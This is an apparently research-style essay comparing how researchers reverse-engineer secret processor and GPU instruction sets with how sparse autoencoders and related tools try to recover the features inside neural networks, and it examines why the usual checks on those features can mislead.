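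Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues studied microcode, the layer below x86 instructions, in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2017). Microcode is internal code that a processor uses to carry out its more complex instructions, and manufacturers can update it after selling the chip. AMD's K8 and K10 processors had no strong check on who had written an update, so the researchers could load their own microcode, run an x86 instruction that triggered it, and look at the registers. They learned enough of the secret format to write working microprograms.

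Wan and colleagues, who built the SASS translator NVLift, used experiments mainly to check what they already suspected. They began with NVIDIA's list of instruction names, the documentation of its intermediate language PTX, and earlier reverse engineering, including the microbenchmarks of Jia and colleagues. They also used documentation from the development kit for the Nintendo Switch, which contains an older NVIDIA chip. For the instruction "IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4", these sources suggest that R0 becomes R7 × R0 + R4.

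To check this, the researchers stop a program in NVIDIA's debugger just before the instruction, put chosen values in the three registers, run one step and read R0. With R7 = 3, R0 = 5 and R4 = 2, the expected result is 17. The result would be 11 if R0 were the number added, and 13 if R7 were. Where an instruction uses the zero register, RZ, the researchers edit the machine code to use R4 instead, so they can choose that value too.

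The 47 instructions that NVLift supports make up 88.39% of the instructions in common NVIDIA libraries, but a program can also contain unsupported instructions, which limits how useful this coverage is. The researchers translated 11 GPU programs and verified five of the translations by compiling them and comparing their results with those of programs compiled from the original source.

### What the programs knew beforehand

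Craaijo's earlier thesis claims that libLISA needs to be told only how to execute an instruction and observe the processor's state, and nothing about how instructions are structured. The 2024 paper is more careful and says that the method uses as little human specification as possible. All of these programs were given some information beforehand.

| Program | What people supplied | What it learned by running code |
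|---|---|---|
| sandsifter | the maximum length, the meaning of each x86 error, a disassembler | which instructions exist and how long they are |
| armshaker | the instruction widths, a disassembler, the signal for an illegal instruction | which undefined words run |
| libLISA | a list of registers and flags, permitted prefixes, formula templates, assumptions about fields and memory access | operands, fields and formulas |
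| *InstrSem* | a small model of the architecture and a program to run instructions | operands, fields and formulas |
| NVLift | names, operands and probable meanings | whether the probable meanings were right |

Some of this knowledge only saves time. For example, libLISA assumes that a bit usually has one purpose, such as choosing a register. If a bit has two, libLISA may miss a field and produce many small groups instead of one large one, but it can still find the right formula for each group.

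The list of registers is more important, because a program can't explain a change that it doesn't record. libLISA records 769 bytes of registers and flags, along with any memory that the instruction uses. It doesn't record the caches, so its model shows no effect for the x86 instruction CLFLUSH, which removes data from a cache.

The explanation a program finds depends most on which candidate formulas it considers. Running an instruction can show what we can't tell from its bytes alone, such as which of two opcodes adds and which subtracts. But unless we test every input, the results also fit a formula that is wrong only for the untested inputs. AL and BL have just 65,536 pairs of values, so we could test their addition on all of them. Two 64-bit registers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and libLISA tries at most two million states. It reports addition because addition is in its templates and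 passes every test. *InstrSem* likewise looks for compact formulas. Both programs rely on the assumption that processors usually do simple things, which is a good assumption for an instruction that engineers designed to be useful.

Testing with random values works poorly for an instruction that somebody designed to hide something. Suppose an addition worked normally unless one register held a particular 64-bit number, in which case it also unlocked a secret mode. Two million uniformly random values would have about a one in nine trillion chance of including that number. libLISA favours numbers with long runs of zeros or ones, so it would almost certainly report an ordinary addition unless the secret number was one of these.

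## What made these recoveries succeed?

libLISA could recover ordinary x86 instructions because it could run any candidate on a chip, and because engineers mostly design instructions to do simple things. Other researchers had a disassembler's text, or original bytes against which to check their own output. Seven conditions might explain the successes:

1. Designed format: somebody laid down a finite set of rules, and a complete answer would match them.
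2. Paired text: the researcher has machine words together with the correct readable text for each.
3. Oracle: a tool or device returns the right answer for any input the researcher chooses.
4. Reuse: a few rules apply to many instructions, so a rule learned from some of them also covers others.
5. Exact test: the researcher can compare a result with a known answer bit by bit, as in a round-trip test.
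6. Visible errors: a mistake leads to a contradiction, a crash or a refusal, and not to a plausible wrong result.
7. Prior knowledge: the researcher knows how people usually build programs and processors.

Even when a recovery has an exact test, its errors may not be visible. The assemblers that Hayes and colleagues generated passed their round-trip tests, but an assembler with too wide a field could still write a wrong bit into a new instruction without warning. F2Asm lowers this risk by rejecting instructions that its examples don't determine.

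### Bytes without text or an oracle

Pettersen and Morrison had no paired text or oracle when they searched for calls and returns, so they had to rely on prior knowledge. That knowledge was enough in only three of six files, and in one of the others it led them to the wrong return instruction.

Xiao's contest team also started from bytes, but wrote two nearly complete disassemblers. The strings in the game partly made up for the lack of paired text, and the team got stuck on the random-number function, which had no strings. This contrast within one program is better evidence for the value of text than a comparison between two projects, which differ in many other ways. But the instructions in that function were also rare, which could explain the difficulty, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

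### Variable-length x86 code

Pettersen and Morrison's search failed completely on x86-64 because it assumes a fixed instruction width. Aznarez and Borgogno name x86 as the next problem for their pipeline, since nobody can tell where an x86 instruction ends without decoding it. A disassembly listing shows where its instructions end, so the pipeline presumably lacks a rule for finding the ends in new code.

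An oracle removes much of this difficulty. sandsifter uses page faults to measure an instruction's length, and libLISA also uses them to measure how much memory an instruction reads or writes. As Craaijo explains, libLISA places the data near the end of an accessible page and moves it back one byte at a time until the fault disappears. The distance from there to the end of the page is the size of the data.

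The oracle also has to be fast. libLISA makes tens of millions of observations for each instruction it analyses. Controlling a test process through a debugging interface would have taken too long, so Craaijo and his co-authors wrote a small program that runs inside a virtual machine, executes the instructions on the real processor, and exchanges requests and results with libLISA through shared memory.

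### Forms that compiled code never uses

Paired text from a large collection of programs can replace an oracle for common instructions, but it contains few examples of rare ones. In *A Study of Rarely Appeared Instructions in an Executable Binary* (2023), 144 kinds of instruction make up about 84% of the total, and roughly 9,000 others make up the rest. Some rare instructions come from handwritten assembly, and others are specific to one compiler.

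The GPU code that Ma and He studied was missing a smaller share of operation names than of forms. Their Blackwell benchmarks used 147 of the 230 names. Many of the missing forms are for graphics. *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, from the open-source graphics driver project Mesa, notes that other sources often leave out graphics-only instructions and refers readers to the code of an older driver.

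A few missing instruction forms can stop an assembler from rebuilding most files. Gai's Rubin encoder supported most of the instructions in GROMACS and cuTile, but it supported every instruction in only four of the 23 GROMACS files and in none of the five cuTile files.

Reuse could fill such gaps if the rules carried over from one form to another. F2Asm reuses rules only within a map, which normally covers one form with one set of modifiers, and there they carry over very well. When Gai extended the encoder with examples from cuTile and GROMACS, 1,504 of the 5,431 new rows added dimensions. Any of the other 3,927 could have contradicted the maps, but none did. This is better evidence than the round trips on the training files that the encoding is affine.

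Rules are less regular across forms. Ma and He found one rounding-mode modifier in 15 different operations, but Hayes and colleagues saw "few consistent rules across different instructions" in earlier generations. NVIDIA could also have chosen a tidier layout for Blackwell. When Ma and He rearranged the fields so that each appeared in fewer positions, the decoding circuit became 16% smaller.

Semantics may allow more reuse than encodings do. Craaijo describes an earlier program, Strata, with which Heule and colleagues derived the meanings of 1,764 x86 instruction variants from those of 58 instructions.

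### Text that omits a distinction

F2Asm exposes many errors by reporting contradictions, but it needs two examples that disagree. nvdisasm prints the same text for some DEPBAR instructions that differ in two bits. Gai found this ambiguity at six places in the code for one Blackwell target and 187 in another, but nowhere in the other three, so someone with only those three collections would have had no warning of it.

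F2Asm also excluded 13,724 observations because it could not safely match an address in the text with the file's own record of that address. It accepted 213 million, and other examples covered the opcodes in the excluded observations.

Aznarez and Borgogno got misplaced fields from language models, and these errors could also have gone unnoticed. While decoding LEGv8, a simplified version of ARM, their pipeline rejected the proposed encoding of a branch instruction because its distance field matched almost none of the samples. The pipeline could make this check only because the listing gave the correct distances.

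### Timing without a complete exact test

Researchers who measure timing can usually run any program on the chip, but they can answer only some questions with an exact test. They can find the exact latency of one instruction by lowering the stall until the result is wrong. No such test exists for a model of the whole chip, and Huerta and colleagues found that models with two different register designs predicted running times about equally well.

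The designed format also helps less here, because an instruction set leaves much of a chip's behaviour unspecified. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a system of software agents that design experiments, run test programs and interpret the measurements. It notes that processors with the same instruction set can differ in how they predict jumps, and that changing one processor's internal configuration can also affect the results. The system's test suite has 26 questions about such behaviour, and a person has to name the property each one asks about in advance. A crash makes an error in a test program visible, but the agents could still draw a wrong conclusion from a program that ran properly.

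### Nine recoveries compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about what the researchers used, not about everything that was available to them.

| Case | Designed format | Paired text | Oracle | Reuse | Exact test | Visible errors | Prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and returns (Pettersen and Morrison) | yes | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | Encoding of two instructions, ranked first in 3 of 6 files |
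| Contest game (Xiao) | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | Encoding and semantics, nearly complete for one program |
| Fermi to Pascal GPUs (Hayes and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | Encoding, enough to rebuild every program they tried |
| Hopper to Rubin GPUs (Gai) | yes | yes | hardly | yes | yes | mostly | yes | Encoding, complete for 3,225 training files and 81.5% to 85.4% of instructions in two new libraries |
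| Blackwell forms (Ma and He) | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | Encoding of 975 forms, of which they checked 354 |
| pi32v2 (Cauquil) | yes | yes | no | partly | no | partly | yes | Encoding and semantics of almost all instructions, with no error rate |
| x86-64 (Craaijo) | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | Encoding of about 118,000 groups per core, semantics for roughly 88% of them |
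| MUFU instructions (Xie and Su) | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Semantics of eight functions, correct for every input |
| Ampere GPU (Huerta and colleagues) | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | Timing, with an average error of 13.98% |

Gai's oracle entry is "hardly" because only ten of the 18,578 files in the main Rubin collection were written as probes. The exact test for x86-64 is partial because libLISA can check its result for any one input against the chip's but can't try every input.

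### Were the GPU encodings copied from NVIDIA?

Researchers copied some of the GPU encodings out of NVIDIA's disassembler, nvdisasm, rather than discovering them, because NVIDIA's engineers had already written them down. For *DocumentSASS*, 0xD0GF00D intercepted the data that nvdisasm copied within memory while it processed a file, then extracted the readable text. That text contains latencies as well as encodings, so 0xD0GF00D suggests that people could look up the latencies instead of writing microbenchmarks. Mesa's developers also link to a list of opcodes that somebody compiled from nvdisasm's error messages.

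Hayes et al. and Gai did more than copy, because they had instruction words and the disassembled text but had to infer the rules that connect the two. The objection still applies to the vocabulary, since NVIDIA's disassemblers named each operation and divided each line into an operation, modifiers and operands. The researchers didn't have to discover that the chip has registers, or that two different instruction words are versions of the same addition.

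A correct encoding can probably only be a copy of the designer's choice. Ma and He designed a different encoding for the same Blackwell fields, which made their sample programs a third smaller and kept the meaning of every instruction. This shows that an instruction's function doesn't determine its bits, so a researcher has to examine NVIDIA's code, tools or chips to find out which encoding NVIDIA chose.

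The disassembler's output leaves out a lot. It gives an instruction's name, such as FFMA, but doesn't define the exact result, so Mesa's developers check their encodings against nvdisasm and check how instructions behave on the hardware. For Kepler chips, cuobjdump printed each word of control bits only as a number. Hayes and colleagues split the words into separate waiting times, and borrowed the name SCHI from the asfermi project because they knew of no official one.

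NVIDIA's tools contain some latencies, as 0xD0GF00D found, but Mesa's developers still rely partly on confidential documents. On their page, they advise anyone who lacks a latency for a recent chip to ask one of two developers, because Red Hat has documentation from NVIDIA under a non-disclosure agreement.

Execution-based recovery answers the objection for x86-64. Strata took its list of instructions from existing software, whereas libLISA searched for them on the chip. libLISA inferred that 00 D8 is an addition from how the registers changed, without any text from Intel or AMD. People supplied the list of registers and the formula templates, but libLISA found the operands and fields and chose the formulas by experiment.

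None of the GPU encodings in the table came from execution alone. *EoSS* combines the two approaches. It extracts instruction specifications from data inside NVIDIA's tools, generates instructions from them, and runs these on real GPUs by patching compiled programs. It covers seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, with 443 to 1,239 executable instruction classes in each generation. Running the instructions provides evidence from outside the disassembler that the descriptions match the chips, and the instructions probably include many forms that compiled programs never use. But an instruction can run without an error even if one of its fields is described wrongly.

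The GPU encoders therefore show that researchers can learn an exact mapping when they are given the vocabulary. The encoders are much weaker evidence that researchers can find the vocabulary themselves, as they must with neural networks.

### Which conditions mattered most?

None of these sources ranks the seven conditions, so the following order is an inference from the nine cases. Other orders could be reasonable.

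Access to correct answers, through either paired text or an oracle, probably mattered most. Pettersen and Morrison had neither and recovered the least. Text and an oracle can partly replace each other, since Gai had plenty of text and made almost no chosen queries, while libLISA had a chip and no text.

The next factors are an exact test and visible errors. Huerta and colleagues could run any program they liked on their GPU, but their model of the whole chip was still wrong by 14% on average. Xie and Su could check every possible input to the MUFU functions, and they matched every output bit for bit. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of an exact test, because a whole GPU is also far more complicated than one of its arithmetic units.

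The third factor is reuse, which largely determines how much work a recovery takes and how far the results extend beyond the examples. Ma and He needed less reuse because NVIDIA's text describes every form separately.

This ranking leaves out designed format and prior knowledge because they hardly vary between the cases, though they may be the most important conditions. The effects of the other conditions are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. For example, a single tool, nvdisasm, provides paired text, serves as an oracle and makes the round-trip test possible.

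### The attempts nobody published

Researchers seldom publish attempts that recovered nothing, which can make a condition shared by many successes look more important than it is. Suppose 100 groups try to decode secret instruction sets, and 90 of them have the manufacturer's disassembler. If a tenth of the groups with it succeed, and a tenth of those without it, we will read about nine successes with a disassembler and one without. The disassembler will look almost essential, although it had no effect on the success rate.

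A published success can show that a condition is unnecessary. libLISA shows that researchers don't need paired text if they can run chosen instructions on the chip, and Cauquil decoded most of the pi32v2 without a round-trip test. But published successes can't show that a condition is necessary, however many there are, because we don't know what happened to the people who tried without it.

Some failures are published, mostly as steps in projects that eventually worked. Aznarez and Borgogno's first design, which used a language model in every stage, failed, as did Pettersen and Morrison's search of cURL before they recompiled it. Such reports are useful because the researchers changed one thing and could see the effect. To learn which of the seven conditions are necessary, we would also need reports of projects that failed completely, especially those that lacked only one condition.

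## How is a feature basis for a neural network learned, and how is it checked?

No disassembler can list a neural network's features, so researchers try to learn them from the network's activations, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs have found many features that people can interpret. It is much less clear whether these are the features the network uses, because partly random features score almost as well on some of the usual tests.

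### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to study why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition, if only a few of the features are active at a time. When five features were often active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it could store more of them, but with some interference between them.

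Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation is a point in a plane, and it stores three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.50, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.50, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then setting a negative result to zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Sums for f₁, f₂, f₃ | Readings |
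|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact for one active feature. With two, it identifies the right features but at half their strength, and with three it finds nothing.

An analyst has to find the directions as well as the strengths. Even with the right directions, the activation (0.50, 0.87) could be f₁ + f₂ or 1.5f₁ + 1.5f₂ + 0.5f₃, because the three directions add up to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues use sparsity to choose between such answers. Superposition only helps a network whose features are rarely active, so they look for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation using only a few at a time. This is an old mathematical problem called sparse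 dictionary learning.

### How an SAE learns directions

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the tables W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations and a candidate feature. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 32 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this meant 73,728 features for 2,304 dimensions.

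Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is a constant λ, chosen by the researcher, times the sum of the numbers in z. Suppose λ is 0.1, the decoder already has the three correct directions, and x is (0.50, 0.87).

| z | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
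| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The penalty rules out the needless third feature, but it also makes the other two look slightly weaker than they are. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

The loss can also be lower for the wrong features. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles, for "dog". A passage about a dog activates both at strength 1, so an SAE with these two directions has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single direction halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of √2λ, about 1.4λ. Training therefore tends to produce an "animal" feature that does not activate for dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.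 *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, includes a test for it.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, were among the first to apply SAEs to language models. They used a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Early work of this kind found features for DNA sequences and legal language, among other things. Researchers later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

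### From a direction to a name

A learned direction is only a list of numbers, so researchers name it after the inputs that activate it. Korznikov and colleagues automated this with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI:

1. They collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
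3. They assemble 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini sees only the description and predicts which passages activate the feature.

The feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

A vague description can still score well. If a feature that responds only to French cities is described as "places", the predictions will usually be right, because most of the random passages mention no place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that human interpretations of features are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when the features activate. The score also depends only on when a feature is active, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

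### What each check can miss

Researchers use several other checks as well, and each leaves some kinds of error undetected.

| Check | What the researcher does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | compares x̂ with x | wrong directions that still rebuild the activation |
| Loss after replacement | puts x̂ in place of x and measures how much worse the network predicts text | wrong directions, and errors that matter only on rare inputs |
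| Automated description | tests whether a description predicts when the feature is active | vague descriptions, and features the network doesn't use |
| Steering | adds the direction to the activations and looks for the concept in the output | what the network normally does with the direction |
| Probing | predicts a known concept from one or a few features | chance matches among thousands of features, and concepts nobody thought to test |

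Researchers often report reconstruction error as explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. This score doesn't depend on how the SAE divides an activation into features, and neither does the network's loss when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x. If x̂ equals x exactly, the network will behave as before, even if the individual directions are meaningless.

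### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per activation. Nobody could know these numbers in advance for a real network.

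They then looked for the learned direction closest to each true one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, reached a similarity of 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

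In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Common features contribute most to the average error, so an SAE that misses the rare ones can still reconstruct well. This is a serious weakness when looking for rare behaviour in a language model.

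Korznikov and colleagues conclude that strong reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but their own reconstruction was only moderately strong, explaining 71% of the variance. The artificial activations contained no noise, so the true features and strengths would have explained 100%, and the lower score was a sign that something was missing. For a real network, nobody knows what the best possible sparse reconstruction would score. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas real concepts tend to occur together.

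### SAEs with random parts

For activations from real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that they had prevented from learning fully. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training. Another kept a random encoder, which largely determined in advance when each feature would activate. In a third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained all of these on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Their main results for Gemma-2-2B were:

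| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test checks whether a researcher can change one fact without changing others. For example, the researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

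These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because an SAE kept "near its random start" can still learn a great deal about the network. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature. A similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction allows a turn of 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The encoder could also learn freely.

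The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features had a description score above 0.7. The probing scores were the most worrying, since in one setting fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. They present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines clearly.

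Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they report that features from a transformer with random parameters can score about as well on automated descriptions as features from a trained one. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. An SAE can then find a feature for a particular word, and another language model can describe it correctly, although the network has learned nothing. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that training created the feature. Trained networks may still contain more abstract features that random ones lack, but the score alone can't show this.

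Paulo and Belrose (2025) also found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

### Replacing parts of a whole model

A transformer layer normally has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which does further calculations on each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. This is a relative of the SAE that takes the activations before an MLP and imitates the MLP's output. Each of its features can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. The researchers then ran the model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs, but kept the original attention.

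The largest transcoder for this model had 10 million features. With it, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To avoid "boring" tokens, the researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. By comparison, F2Asm rebuilt its training programs with no wrong bytes.

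To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the transcoder's errors back and held the attention pattern fixed. These steps guarantee that the resulting model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. They drew graphs of how features influence each other and tested them by switching off features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

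Different steps can produce the same output, as with the two register designs that predicted GPU running times about equally well. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered one layer produced a chain of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features in the first layer. If the original model uses the longer chain, the simpler graph omits part of how it works.

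The method leaves parts of the model unexplained. On one prompt, the graph traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input, and the rest came from reconstruction errors that nobody could interpret. Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph showed that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, because the method doesn't explain attention. On a disguised request for malware, errors made up almost the whole graph for the disguised words, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the model to refuse.

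### Steering and the case for SAEs

Researchers also want to use features for practical tasks, such as making a model write about a chosen concept. Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to compare ways of doing this, and reported that even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also found that SAEs underperformed on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite both results as reasons for doubt.

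Defenders of SAEs reply that steering can fail because the researcher picked the wrong feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close on *AxBench* to LoRA, a method that retrains a model by adding small adjustments to its parameters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had similarly argued that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features".

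This is a fair reply to the claim that SAEs contain nothing useful for steering. But supervision requires someone to know in advance which concept to look for, so the result gives less support to the hope that SAEs can find an unknown vocabulary. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that the parts of their procedure that rely only on interpreting features, without supervision, still selected features with a surprisingly strong causal effect on the labelled concepts. They also found that having very few active features may not be crucial for steering, contrary to an earlier study. If that is right, successful steering is weak evidence that the sparsity penalty has found the network's own features.

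Comparisons with supervised methods also leave out an advantage of SAEs, which is that they produce a list of candidate features without the researcher specifying any concepts in advance. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can detect only a concept the researcher has already specified. An SAE can therefore be useful for finding unexpected concepts even if it is worse than a probe at detecting known ones.

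### SAEs in 2026

Researchers are still arguing about how to test SAEs. *CE-Bench* (2025) proposed a benchmark based on contrasts, and a May 2026 paper is titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Some researchers use SAEs alongside other methods and treat the features as a rough guide.

The main tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) is the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model is likely to say, now or later, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts. Each direction already has a name, its token. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for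 the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby".

Their results also show why explained variance can be misleading. They split the model's average activation for a concept into a part made from a few of these token directions, which had only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could therefore explain more than 90% of the variance and still lose most of what the model needs to report a concept.

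Gurnee and colleagues call SAEs a "useful first-pass tool" but warn that SAE features may combine things that should be separate. They used an SAE to look at what the lens leaves out. At most about 15% of the SAE features in any layer pointed clearly to a few tokens, not counting features that simply made the model produce a particular next token. Many of the others were about details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

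Each direction in the lens stands for a single token, so the lens could show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". In some layers, the SAE features that most closely matched token directions affected the next MLP more strongly than the token directions themselves did. Gurnee and colleagues think these SAE features may be closer to the directions the model uses.

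## Which of the conditions for success does a neural network meet?

Anyone who has a network's weights can run better experiments on it than most researchers can run on a secret chip. But they have no correct answers to check their results against, because nobody wrote down what the activations mean. The table applies the seven conditions to an ordinary language model. Its entries are judgements, like the ratings of the nine recoveries.

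| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designed format | no | engineers designed the architecture, but training produced the features |
| Paired text | no | there are no correct descriptions of the internal states |
| Oracle | partly | experiments show the effects of a feature but not its meaning |
| Reuse | unclear | some features work in many situations, but the evidence is thin |
| Exact test | partly | possible for the network's output, but not for its features |
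| Visible errors | partly | researchers can measure an error but have to judge its importance |
| Prior knowledge | little | mostly the assumption that features are directions and rarely active |

### Unlimited experiments without labels

Researchers who have the weights can read every parameter, record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. They can therefore observe the network's whole state, whereas libLISA didn't record the caches. If the owner of a commercial model keeps the weights secret, only the owner's staff can do these experiments.

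The results are harder to interpret, though. When libLISA changed BL, AL changed too, and because both registers held ordinary numbers, the addition was easy to recognise. Changing one activation in the middle of a network alters thousands of later ones, and nobody knows what any of these activations stand for. People can read only the input and the output, so they have to work inwards from those.

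### When sparse directions have only one solution

Without labels, researchers rely on an assumption about what features are like. SAEs assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list. Under strict conditions, this assumption is enough to determine the directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write each data point as

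y = Aa

where the columns of A are the m true directions and a lists their strengths, of which at most k are not zero. They assume that two different lists of this kind never produce the same y, which they call the spark condition. Suppose someone finds another table B that also rebuilds every data point exactly from at most k of its m columns. If there are enough suitable data points, then

A = BPD

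where P only changes the order of the columns and D only multiplies each column by a constant. The two tables therefore contain the same directions.

The three directions 120 degrees apart, f₁, f₂ and f₃, show why this can work. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines through the origin. A table with three columns can rebuild each activation from a single column only if it has one column along each line. If two features can be active at once, the activations fill the whole plane. We could then turn all three directions by 30 degrees and still rebuild every activation from two of them. The spark condition fails when two features are active because f₁ + f₂ is the same point as −f₃.

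The condition is easier to meet in more dimensions. It requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, so the space needs at least 2k dimensions. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues made had 100 dimensions and about 20 active features each. Random directions in that space satisfy the condition unless more than 50 features are active at once, which would almost never happen.

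Yet three of their four SAE designs failed to find those directions. The theorem applies only if the reconstruction is exact, and theirs was far from exact, so these failures don't contradict it. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information, but Hillar and Sommer don't prove that any particular learning method will find the directions.

Hillar and Sommer's guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. One version requires k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k features, which is about 10⁵³ samples for 3,200 features and k = 20. They note that experiments suggest far fewer may be enough, and the success of TopK supports this.

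The requirement that every combination occur is a more serious problem for real networks, because some combinations never do. For example, a passage about a dog is always about an animal. If the "dog" direction is active only alongside "animal", a table with the directions "animal" and "animal plus dog" can rebuild the same activations, and we can't tell which table is right from any amount of text. Real activations may also contain parts that aren't sparse sums, and Hillar and Sommer left noisy data to future work.

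Even where the theorem applies, it determines the set of directions but not what any of them means. To learn what a direction does, a researcher has to run the network, just as they would need a chip or other evidence beyond the bytes to learn which of two relabelled opcodes adds. The theorem also leaves the order and scale of the columns unknown. The order doesn't matter, but the scale matters slightly, because without it a strength of 2 in one feature can't be compared with a strength of 2 in another.

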